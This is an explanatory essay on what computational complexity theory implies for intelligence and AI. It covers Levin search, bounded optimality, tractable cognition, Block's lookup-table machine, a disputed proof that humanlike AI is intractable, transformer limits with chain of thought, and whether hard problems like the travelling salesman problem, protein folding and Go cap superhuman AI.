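Researchers disagree about whether we can learn much about intelligence from such an ideal. Shane Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and consider it unnecessary or wrong to include limited resources in the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems like a human, its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent than a human. The AI researcher Pei Wang, in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, answers that intelligence is coping with too little knowledge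 and too few resources. Much of this dispute is about what the word "intelligence" means, but Wang also makes the factual point that a system that works well with limited resources need not become more like AIXI as it gets more of them.

### Levin search

In the 1970s the mathematician Leonid Levin described a method that any computer can run. It solves any problem whose answers are easy to check, without knowing anything else about the problem. In round k, it does the following:

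1. Take every program of at most k bits. Run a program of length l for 2ᵏ⁻ˡ steps, so that each extra bit of length halves its time.
2. Test anything that a program outputs.
3. If no answer passes, begin round k + 1, in which every program gets twice as long.

Levin search uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total for round k to at most 2ᵏ steps. Suppose a 10-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps, including the test. It first has enough time in round 20, when it gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps. The rounds up to and including that one take at most about two million steps in total.

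Levin search takes roughly 2ˡ × t steps if a program of length l can find and check the answer in t steps. The blog post *Searching for Bobby Fisher* gives this bound and notes that no method can be faster by more than the factor 2ˡ. This factor depends only on the program, so it stays the same as the problem gets bigger. If P equals NP, Levin search, which anyone could write down today, solves every solvable Sudoku in polynomial time.

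The factor is huge even for short programs. For a 100-bit program, which is about 14 characters at seven bits each, it is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If that program would solve a problem in one second, Levin search could need 4 × 10²² years on the same machine. Husfeldt's 23-character "Hello, world!" program has a factor of about 3 × 10⁴⁸.

Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, asked whether the search overhead could grow like a fixed power of the program's length instead. This is unlikely because it would make P equal NP. Every solvable Sudoku has a fairly short program that prints the solution, so the search would find it quickly. Later versions of Levin search give more time to programs that resemble ones that worked on earlier problems. They are faster than the original only if the new problems are similar to the old ones.

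### When is another minute of thought worth it?

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people usually satisfice, meaning they look for an option that is good enough rather than the best one. Suppose the options have values spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a chooser examines them one at a time and takes the first above 90. On average, this takes ten looks and yields a value of 95. Finding the best of a thousand options takes a thousand looks and yields about 99.9.

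The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* classifies Simon's and Cherniak's proposals as changes to the standard of rationality. Others, including the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, kept the old standard and studied how people fall short of it. The choice depends partly on whether a person can have a duty to do something impossible. Simon's standard doesn't explain why the threshold should be 90 and not 80. He suggested that people raise their threshold when good options are easy to find and lower it when they are not.

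The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking, proposed a more exact rule. Ordinary decision theory tells people to choose whatever has the highest expected value. Good called this Type I rationality. Type II rationality also subtracts the cost of the thinking. A further step of thought is worthwhile if

(expected value of the best choice after the step) − (expected value of the best choice now) > cost of the step.

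A traveller with a complicated train timetable in her pocket can go by bus or train. The bus takes 50 minutes. The train takes 30 minutes if a direct service is running today and 60 if not, and she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of a direct one. The train's expected time is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 60 = 48 minutes, so if she has to choose at once, she should take the train.

Working through the timetable properly would take five minutes and give her the right answer. She would then take the train if it is direct and the bus if it isn't, for an expected journey of 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 50 = 42 minutes. A quick glance would take one minute but give her the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, whether or not the train is direct. If she acts on that answer, the expected journey is 44.8 minutes.

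| What she does | Thinking | Expected journey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the train at once | 0 minutes | 48 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Glances at the timetable | 1 minute | 44.8 minutes | 45.8 minutes |
| Works it out properly | 5 minutes | 42 minutes | 47 minutes |

The glance is the best choice, although it is less reliable than the full calculation. Once she has glanced, the full calculation would take five minutes and save less than three more, so she should stop. The timetable already determines whether the train is direct, so a logically omniscient traveller would have known from the start. She is left with a probability of 40 per cent only because she has not yet worked out what the timetable implies.

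The rule has two problems. First, a single step of thought may look worthless even though two steps together would change her mind. Second, calculating those totals would take most people much longer than a minute. If she has to decide whether the calculation is worth doing, she needs another calculation, and so on without end.

### The best program for a machine

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian found a way to stop this regress in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They asked which program a machine should run, instead of what it should decide at each moment. Let M be a machine, E an environment and U a measure of success. A program is bounded optimal if it does at least as well as any other program that M can run:

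π* = the program π, among those M can run, with the highest expected U when M runs π in E.

The program can follow a fixed rule instead of calculating how long to deliberate. For the traveller, the rule might be to look at timetables for one minute. The program's score already reflects its running time, because the train can leave while the machine is still computing. A faster machine might have a different best program, such as one that reads the whole timetable.

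A real machine can hold only finitely many programs, so one of them must be best, and unlike AIXI, it is certain to fit on the machine. But finding it is hard, because even a thousand bits of program memory allow about 10³⁰¹ possibilities. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, it does as well as the best program on the original machine in all sufficiently hard environments. This makes it easier to prove that a design is good, though the factor has to be small for the result to be useful in practice.

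Samuel Gershman, Eric Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum (2015) combined these ideas with work on the brain in *Computational Rationality*. They proposed that brains, minds and machines all try to choose actions with high expected value while taking into account the computation required. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) turned this into a research method in *Resource-Rational Analysis*. A researcher describes the problem people face, lists the mental operations they might use and how much computation each requires, works out the best strategy, and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions.

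The method can make apparent mistakes look reasonable. Suppose the evidence gives option A a 0.7 probability of being the better one. Someone who weighs the evidence exactly will choose A and be right 70 per cent of the time. Someone who imagines one outcome at random from those odds and acts on it will be right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time. Imagining three outcomes and following the majority raises this only to about 61 per cent. If imagining takes time and there are many decisions to make, imagining one outcome per decision may be the best policy, even though it looks careless.

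A researcher can also explain almost any behaviour by choosing the right costs, so the method explains little unless the costs come from independent evidence, such as measured reaction times. Finding the best strategy can also be infeasible. If evolution found it, we still have to explain how evolution solved that problem. Evolution need not have found the best strategy, but if it didn't, there is less reason to assume that people's strategies are optimal.

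### Must a theory of the mind be tractable?

Cognitive scientists often separate what the mind computes from how it computes it. A theorist might propose, for example, that people choose the most probable explanation of what they see, and leave the procedure for later. Complexity theory connects the two questions because some tasks have no feasible procedure. Isaac, Szymanik and Verbrugge survey this connection in *Logic and Complexity in Cognitive Science*.

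In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argued that people's mental abilities must be feasible to compute, so a theory that gives them an infeasible task is wrong or incomplete. Parallel processing in the brain doesn't solve this problem. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons checked a separate share of a truth table, the check could cover only about 36 more beliefs.

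One version of the thesis requires polynomial time, but Van Rooij prefers a less strict one, because a task that takes exponential time in general can still be easy when some feature of it is small. Suppose a person has 1,000 beliefs, but only 20 of them are entangled in a way that forces the mind to try combinations. A method that takes 2²⁰ × 1,000 steps, or about a billion, would be feasible, whereas trying every combination of all 1,000 would not. Computer scientists call such tasks fixed-parameter tractable. This also answers the objection that NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, because if people meet only easy cases, theorists should identify what makes them easy.

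Bayesian models of the mind describe people as updating probabilities over possible causes, a calculation that is NP-hard in general. Defenders usually reply that the brain only approximates it, for instance by drawing a few samples. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij (2011) rejected this reply in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure*, citing proofs that approximating the calculation is also intractable if the model has no further restrictions.

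Even approximating a probability can be as hard as deciding whether a Sudoku has a solution. A program could fill a puzzle's blanks at random and then check whether the grid is valid. The probability of a valid grid is exactly zero if the puzzle has no solution, and tiny but positive if it has one. Any method that always estimates probabilities to within a factor of ten must tell these cases apart, so it can decide whether any Sudoku has a solution. Getting within 0.01 of the true probability is easy here, because an estimate of zero is close enough. But Bayesian reasoners have to update on evidence, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even this looser kind of accuracy is NP-hard for updated probabilities.

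Sampling has the same problem. A mind could imagine many possible histories and keep those that match what it has seen. But if it has observed 40 independent details, each with a 50% chance of occurring, only about one history in a trillion will match them all. Better sampling methods work far more efficiently on many problems, but no fast method works on every problem unless there are fast randomised algorithms for NP-hard problems.

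Kwisthout and colleagues argued that approximation alone does not make an infeasible task feasible, not that brains never sample or that Bayesian models are false. A defender of a Bayesian model has to name a restriction that does make the task feasible, such as a limit on how many causes interact at once. Experimenters could then test the theory by giving people problems that break the restriction. If the theory is right, people should be much slower or much less accurate on those problems.

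## Has anyone proved that human-level AI needs infeasible computation?

Nobody has proved that human-level AI needs infeasible computation, although van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) believe they have in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. Van Rooij has also argued that people's mental abilities must be feasible to compute. The two claims are compatible because a program that takes little computation to run can still be very hard to find.

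### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1950 Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, by the philosopher Ned Block (1981), describes a machine that would pass without doing any reasoning. If the test lasts an hour and typing speed is limited, only finitely many conversations are possible. Block's machine has a table with a sensible reply for every one of them. When the judge types something, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the reply.

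The table shows that passing a test of fixed length is computable, so anyone who thinks machines must fail it has to argue about how much computation passing takes. Aaronson used this argument against the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no computer can match a human mathematician. Under the theorem, a consistent set of formal rules that covers arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but Penrose believed mathematicians can see that their rules are consistent. Critics replied that mathematicians are sometimes wrong about this, as Gottlob Frege was about his own system, and that a computer may make mistakes too.

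Aaronson's answer doesn't depend on who is right about Gödel. He assumed that two people would never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one of them decided that the other was conscious, a generous limit, since people often decide within seconds. At most about 2^(10²⁰) conversations fit within that limit, so a finite table can hold a reply to each. Penrose had objected that a table could just as well hold false theorems, so it would be right only by luck. Aaronson thought this objection shifted the question from what a machine can do to what goes on inside it.

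In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) estimated the size of Block's table. He let the judge type 500 characters at a time. With 95 symbols, there are about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸ possible messages, nearly all of them gibberish. Restricting the judge to common words, plus a few invented names and some punctuation, still leaves about 3 × 10³⁶⁷. Over 50 turns, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations. Lloyd estimated that the matter in the observable universe could store about 10⁹⁰ bits, which is too few to hold even the replies to the judge's first message.

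Block thought his machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster". McDermott disagreed, because the table could be built from a program that modelled a person well enough to pass. Such a program can reach only finitely many states in an hour, so a second program could work out its reply to every possible series of messages in advance and store the results. The table would then be the same program with all its computation done beforehand. Each reply would take a single lookup, but someone would first have had to run the program on more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ conversations. A fair measure of the resources required has to include that preparation and the memory, as well as the time each reply takes.

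### Is every program as wasteful as the table?

Aaronson suggested that Penrose could instead have argued that every program that passes the test needs time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. No program could then do much better than the table, and no computer that fits in the universe could imitate a person.

He looked for evidence but found none convincing. The best evidence would be people who could solve NP-complete problems quickly, which no known computer can do. Such people could also factor numbers with hundreds of digits, because factoring is in NP. But people are much worse at factoring than computers.

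Human talent might instead lie elsewhere, for example in writing poetry. But if writing a great poem is harder than any problem in NP, no polynomial-time program can even recognise a great poem, because if one could, writing great poems would be in NP.

People might also be unusually good at hard problems that contain a pattern. Anyone can see that 1,001 pigeons won't fit into 1,000 holes without sharing, but many standard logic programs, given the puzzle as a list of conditions, try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. In 2011 Aaronson suggested that people might have this kind of advantage in work such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem and designing faster algorithms.

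Conversation also has a lot of structure that the table doesn't use. McDermott imagines a judge who says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. The table needs a separate copy of everything that could follow for each possible name, while a program can store the name and handle every case with the same code. If the judge mentions 20 such facts, each with a thousand possible values, the table needs 10⁶⁰ copies, while the program needs only 20 places to store the facts.

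McDermott doubted that any short list of tricks like this would shrink the table enough. He thought that would take serious AI research, which has since produced language models. An hour's conversation might run to 10,000 tokens, which a model with a trillion weights can process in about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations. Doubling the conversation's length multiplies that by between two and four, so the number of operations grows polynomially.

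In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported an experiment in which judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with the language model GPT-4.5. When the model was told to play a particular kind of character, the judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Experts with several hours would make the test much harder, but the result makes it hard to believe that humanlike conversation requires anything like Block's table.

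None of this disproves Aaronson's speculation for the longest and most demanding tests. Nobody is close to proving it either, since nobody has even proved that P ≠ NP. Kalai's variant, in which an efficient program exists but takes exponential computation to find, is harder to test. Training has already found programs that converse well, but if they still lack some human ability, finding an efficient program that has it could take exponential computation.

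### What the brain shows

A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections between them, and humans pass the test. If a computer can imitate all these parts with a feasible amount of computation, an efficient human-level program exists. Aaronson notes that this would explain why nobody has proved such programs impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the principle behind this argument, that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. They regard human beings as complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and therefore conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human abilities, is mathematically impossible.

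Landgrebe and Smith may be right that no model could predict a particular person, since chaos alone might prevent anyone from calculating what she will say next Tuesday. But a machine can be as capable as she is without saying the same things, just as her colleagues can. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that high test scores prove little, because test questions leak into the training data and companies tune their models to the tests. But AI has also proved theorems that nobody had proved before, which leaked test questions can't explain.

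Even if a computer could imitate a brain, engineers might not be able to find the right program. Evolution found a design, but that took about four billion years and may have required luck. Gödel guessed in a 1972 letter that a theorem would one day refute the usual account of how humans evolved. He thought the laws of physics were as unlikely to form a human body within geological time as the atmosphere was to separate by chance into its components. Aaronson sees no reason to prefer this guess to modern biology, but he adds that complexity theorists can't yet calculate whether four billion years is long enough.

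Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses evolution to argue against the sceptics. If physical processes on Earth produced people, and producing them is infeasible when P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Of the two, he finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP. But a search that needs exponentially more computation as the problem grows can still succeed when the problem is small enough, and evolution searched across a whole planet. The unlikely event is also less absurd than it sounds, because in a large enough universe it would happen somewhere, and any observers would find themselves on a planet where it had happened.

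Engineers do have one great advantage over evolution, which is that they can study people who already exist.

### Learning from examples of human behaviour

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who tries to build a humanlike program by machine learning. Ingenia has perfect data and can use any method that anyone will ever invent. The data are pairs (s, b), where s describes a situation and b is something a person might do in it. A probability distribution D determines how often each pair turns up. The task, which the paper names AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A that fits in the available memory and satisfies

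Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of humanlike behaviours in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a random choice would be humanlike. If 4 of 100 behaviours are humanlike, this probability is 4 per cent. The program has to beat random choice by a margin of ε(n), which can be tiny as long as it doesn't shrink faster than one over some fixed power of n. Ingenia's method may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success meets the same condition.

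The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver is given strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and is guaranteed that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to decide which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can solve it if, as most specialists believe, NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms.

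The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and its label as a behaviour.
3. Run the method many times and test each resulting program on new strings.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so Ingenia's fast method can't exist.

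Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that existing AI systems must be wrong in exponentially many situations. They think anything companies build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human only until someone tests it properly, and they cite studies in which apparent human likeness disappeared under harder tests. They also point out that their theorem would hold even if everything a mind does is feasible to compute, because the difficulty lies in finding the program. This is close to Kalai's suggestion, and to Husfeldt's argument that nobody knows how to search for a superintelligent program.

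### The gap in the proof

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the second step because the labelled strings in Perfect-vs-Chance need not have anything to do with people. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as a description of human behaviour, but their proof needs a method that learns from every distribution that a fast program can sample. They have therefore ruled out a universal learner, whereas Ingenia only needs a method that works on people. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that, under standard assumptions, some easily computed functions are infeasible to learn from examples.

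A cipher can produce data that nobody can feasibly learn from. Suppose each of a set of random 128-bit strings is labelled with the first bit of its AES encryption under a secret key. A short program that contains the key predicts every label, but without the key, no known feasible method does noticeably better than guessing. Human behaviour is much more regular. Chess players follow the rules, for instance, so a learner can rule out most distributions over moves before it starts.

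Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out things machines can already learn. If human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the mathematics is unchanged and implies that learning to label the photographs is infeasible. But a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The argument would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones. Similarly, people can solve newspaper Sudokus even though Sudoku is NP-hard in general.

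Van Rooij and colleagues set the theorem's standard low so that failing to meet it would be more significant, but one line of code meets it for at least one kind of human behaviour. Suppose the situation is a page of English and the behaviour is the writer's choice of the next word. A random guess from a vocabulary of 50,000 words is right once in 50,000 times. About one English word in twenty is "the", so a program that always guesses "the" is right 2,500 times as often, however long the page is.

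Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people with pencil and paper can carry out any algorithm, including a cipher. Guerzhoy answers that people usually write down their intermediate steps, which makes their behaviour easier to learn, and that they may only ever follow algorithms for which code already exists. If the data left out a secret key, no learner could predict the encrypted messages, but that would tell us little about intelligence. The repair also conflicts with the theorem's own standard, which averages over all situations, so a program could fail whenever someone enciphers a message by hand and still pass by doing well the rest of the time.

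A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical definition of humanlike behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Many image-recognition networks, for example, apply the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody has proved that learning humanlike behaviour is feasible, either. Its feasibility depends on the structure of human behaviour, which no theorem describes.

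His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest have kept to their conclusion. In their 2026 article *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, they still describe AI systems as decoys and cite the theorem in support.

### What a language model can compute in one pass

Guerzhoy's 2026 paper sorts objections to language models by the kind of limit they involve. Many are about learning, meaning that a model could in principle do the task but can't learn how from a feasible amount of data. An objection about capacity is stronger, because it implies that no choice of weights would work. N-gram models, an older kind of language model, had a capacity limit because they predicted each word from a fixed number of preceding words. Such a model can't add two arbitrarily long numbers, however much text it has learned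 from, because the digits it needs may lie too far back.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in all its input tokens at once and passes them through a fixed number of layers, often around a hundred. Each layer computes an update for every position in the text, using information from other positions. These updates happen in parallel, but each layer needs the output of the one before, so the number of layers limits how many consecutive steps the model can take before it produces a token.

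William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023) made this limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They proved that if a transformer does arithmetic with about log n digits on an input of n tokens, a single pass can compute only what a constant-depth threshold circuit can. Such a circuit is a network of simple units that each check whether enough of their inputs are on, and it has the same number of layers however long the input is. These circuits can sort lists and multiply long numbers, but most specialists believe that many problems in P are beyond them.

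Suppose five cups in a row each hide a different coin, and a model has to work out where the coins are after n swaps. A person would follow the swaps one at a time, but a parallel machine can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 20 rounds for a million swaps. The number of rounds still grows with n, and specialists believe that no fixed number of layers is enough for every n. But a model with a hundred layers might handle any list that fits in its input. Having a fixed number of layers matters more when a model has to predict what an arbitrary computer program will print, because each step may depend on the one before and nobody knows a general way to skip steps.

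### Writing out the steps

These limits apply to a single pass. A model can write down an intermediate result and use it as input on the next pass, a method called chain of thought. In the cup game, it can write out the new arrangement after each swap, so it only has to work out one swap at a time.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, calculated how much this helps.

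| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve |
| About log n | Slightly more |
| About n | Also every problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as the cup game |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The stronger results depend on a small change to the standard transformer design. With that change and enough tokens, a transformer can imitate an ordinary computer step by step and so solve every problem that has a polynomial-time algorithm. The remaining limit therefore applies to other computers as well, which is claim 1 and doesn't support claim 3.

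The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Mistakes also accumulate over long chains of steps. A model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time completes 1,000 steps without a mistake in about 37 per cent of attempts, and 10,000 steps in about one attempt in 22,000. To complete long chains reliably, it needs some way to check its work and correct mistakes, as people do.

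Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka (2025) are more pessimistic in *Hallucination Stations*. Their argument starts from the work a transformer does on n tokens, which grows like n²d, where d is the number of values it keeps for each token. Theorists have proved that some problems take longer than any such bound allows. Sikka and Sikka conclude that language models can't solve these problems and often can't check the answers either. One of their examples is checking that a delivery route is the shortest possible.

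The argument works for a model that has to answer in one pass, but even then not all the examples fit. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps by the standard method, but the tables fill at least 2n² tokens, and the model does more than n³ steps just by processing them. Constant-depth threshold circuits can also do this multiplication.

A model that writes more tokens makes more passes and so does more computation. Sikka and Sikka anticipated this reply and answered that each pass is as limited as before, and that real models write far fewer tokens than the hardest tasks would require. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that many limited passes can add up to any polynomial-time computation, which answers the first point. The second point is true for some tasks, such as those that would require 2¹⁰⁰ tokens, but no person could write that many either.

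Developers now train models to reason at length before answering and connect them to other software. For example, the Claude model that traced the elliptic-curve seeds wrote a program to do the search. Sikka and Sikka themselves mention combining language models with other components as a way to reduce the problem.

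## Do hard problems keep AI close to the human level?

A language model that writes out its steps faces the same limits as any other computer, but those limits don't determine how far a machine could surpass people. According to claim 2, it couldn't surpass us by much, because the problems that stop us would soon stop a smarter machine too.

### Who makes the argument

The novelist Ramez Naam made the argument in early 2014, in two guest posts for fellow novelist Charles Stross. He began with computational chemistry, which uses the laws of physics to calculate how molecules behave. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when the field began in the 1950s, but the calculations are still hard because the work grows much faster than the molecule. Even the fastest methods, which are also the least accurate, take about N² steps for a molecule of size N. Naam thought most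 interesting real-world problems were like this, and he based a model of self-improving AI on the same idea.

If a chemist got a trillion times more computing power, a method that takes N² steps for a molecule of size N could handle molecules a million times larger. One of the most accurate methods in common use takes about N⁷ steps, so its limit would rise only about 52-fold. For a method that takes 2ᴺ steps, the extra power would add only about 40 to N. Naam called all such problems "non-linear", a term too broad to distinguish huge gains from tiny ones.

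In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) admired the posts but disagreed. He compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several unknown quantities.

In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*, Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that some problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who can make progress on them need not fear for their jobs, at least for now. His historical example is NASA, which once employed people to do arithmetic by hand. Machines took over that work, and the agency now has far more programmers and mathematicians than it had human computers in the 1960s.

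But if thinking is computation, a problem that is hard for every computer is hard for brains too. People would need some other advantage to keep those jobs. In 2018, Myhrvold also mentioned running over rough ground as a task that would be all but impossible for machines in the foreseeable future. Four years later, a team in Zurich reported that its four-legged robot had climbed a Swiss mountain slightly faster than the time suggested for human hikers.

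Keith Adams, an engineer who helped to start Facebook's AI laboratory, made a more recent version of the argument in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026). He points out that "intelligence" has no mathematical definition, so nobody can prove theorems about what a superintelligence could do. "Hardness" has a mathematical definition that applies to every possible solver. His examples are the travelling salesman problem, the problem of setting switches to satisfy a list of conditions, and the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. He argues that people face such problems everywhere, and that a superintelligence would too. He also suggests using hard problems to confine AIs, as cryptographers use them to keep out eavesdroppers.

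Adams grants that nobody has proved P ≠ NP, though he says all serious researchers believe it. He concludes that fears about superintelligence are too vague to justify extreme measures such as halting research. Computational hardness alone can't support that conclusion, because a machine could be as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice and still be unable to break a good cipher.

### Eight steps from hard problems to weak AI

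In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen fills in the missing premises. His version of the argument has eight steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or harder.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly larger rewards.
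5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will make little difference.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together will make little difference.
8. So AI will make little difference.

Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers each of the first five questionable or false. The first two conflate several things that complexity theory distinguishes. NP-hardness concerns methods that give an exact answer on every input, including the worst. An agent may need only a good answer on the inputs it meets, or may be able to change the task. For example, a warehouse robot with poor vision can follow barcodes stuck to the floor.

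Adams's own examples illustrate the gap. For the knapsack problem, a computer can round the items' values and build a table of the lightest set of items that reaches each total. With 100 items, this gets within 1 per cent of the best value in around 100 million steps, whatever the items' weights and values. For the switch problem, Branwen cites a program that handled planning problems with more than a million switches and 100 million conditions. The travelling salesman problem has the most detailed records.

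### How hard is the travelling salesman problem in practice?

University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a newspaper report that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That is roughly right for exhaustive search, since checking all of the about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ possible round trips at a billion a second would take 800 years. But a method from 1962 finds the best route through each small set of cities and uses the results to find the best routes through larger sets. For n cities it takes about n²2ⁿ steps, so a laptop running at the same speed would need about two seconds for 22 cities.

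That method would still take far too long for the bars, because there are about 2 × 10³⁶⁷³⁰⁸ possible tours. But in 2025 the mathematician William Cook and three colleagues found the shortest tour, which takes 178 days to walk, and proved that no other tour is even a second shorter.

Finding the shortest tour took less computation than proving that it was the shortest. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* recounts that Keld Helsgaun ran a heuristic that improves a tour by exchanging a few links at a time. After an hour he had a tour only 0.09 per cent longer than the shortest. By the next day he had the shortest one, though no one had yet proved it. The project took three months and about 44 years of processor time, most of it for the proof.

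The proof works by finding a length that no tour can beat:

1. Give each possible link between two stops a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the tour uses the link and ½ means that it half uses it. The numbers at each stop must add up to 2, because a tour arrives once and leaves once.
2. Find the numbers that give the shortest total length. A computer can do this quickly. The result can't be longer than the best tour, because every real tour is among the candidates.
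3. Add a rule that every real tour obeys but this result breaks, and solve again. For example, the first answer for six cities might be two separate triangles. A new rule then requires at least two links between the two groups.
4. When new rules stop helping, pick a link and consider separately the tours that use it and the tours that don't.

Each new rule can raise the lower limit. When the limit reaches the length of the tour already found, that tour must be the shortest.

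Size is a poor guide to how hard a traveling salesman problem is. One research group needed about 250 years of processor time for a tour of 49,687 British pubs, but 128 days for a tour of 109,399 stars, according to University of Waterloo's *hyg109399*. In 1949 the mathematician Julia Robinson gave 50 cities as an example of a moderately large problem. P ≠ NP would mean that no method scales well on every map, but in *Exact solutions to the traveling salesman problem*, Cook objects to the popular inference that nobody can solve realistic examples exactly.

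| Stops | Length compared with the shortest tour |
|---|---|
| 81,998 bars in South Korea | exactly the shortest |
| 85,900 points in a chip design | exactly the shortest |
| 109,399 stars | exactly the shortest |
| 1,904,711 places around the world | at most 0.0471 per cent longer |
| 1.33 billion stars | at most 0.38 per cent longer |

The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* dates the chip tour to 2005–06, and the university's *3D Star TSPs* gives the figure for the largest set of stars.

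The world tour also gives claim 2 some support. University of Waterloo's *World TSP* lists a record of 7,515,756 kilometres, set in October 2025, and a proof that no tour is shorter than 7,512,218 kilometres. So no machine, however intelligent, can shorten the record by more than 3,538 kilometres. The record has improved by only 0.02 per cent since September 2003. But there is almost no room for improvement because heuristics already do so well, which is the reverse of the reason claim 2 gives. A machine can also do far better than an unaided person, who would need 22 days just to read out the list of stops at one a second.

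### Protein folding and Go

Naam also cited protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed in his 1972 Nobel lecture that the sequence of amino acids fully determines the shape. If so, the sequence already contained the information needed to predict the shape, and the obstacle was computation. If each link in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Computer scientists have proved that finding the best one is NP-hard even in some very simplified models.

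DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 largely solved the practical problem in 2020. In that year's blind test of prediction methods, its median score was 92.4 out of 100; a score of about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement. *Introductory Notes* (2026), an essay in the journal *Dædalus*, reports that the team has released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known.

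AlphaFold's success is consistent with the theorems because they cover every possible chain, including many that living cells don't use. The proteins in living cells have to fold quickly and reliably, and evolution has had a long time to get rid of chains that don't. AlphaFold could learn the resulting regularities from well over 100,000 protein shapes that laboratories had measured. It does less well on proteins with few known relatives, where it has fewer regularities to use.

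Go is harder still in theory. When the board can be any size, deciding who will win is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. PSPACE contains NP and is probably larger. Branwen points out that this counts against Myhrvold's argument that hard mathematics would protect human jobs, because Myhrvold himself cited Go as something machines had already mastered.

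The theorem doesn't apply to the real board, which is always 19 by 19, but that board has about 10¹⁷² arrangements of stones and empty points, too many for any program to search exhaustively. DeepMind's AlphaGo still beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in 2016. A year later its successor, which had learned without any human games, beat that version 100–0. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years and were still far from the best possible play. Nobody knows how much better programs could get, because nobody has worked out perfect play.

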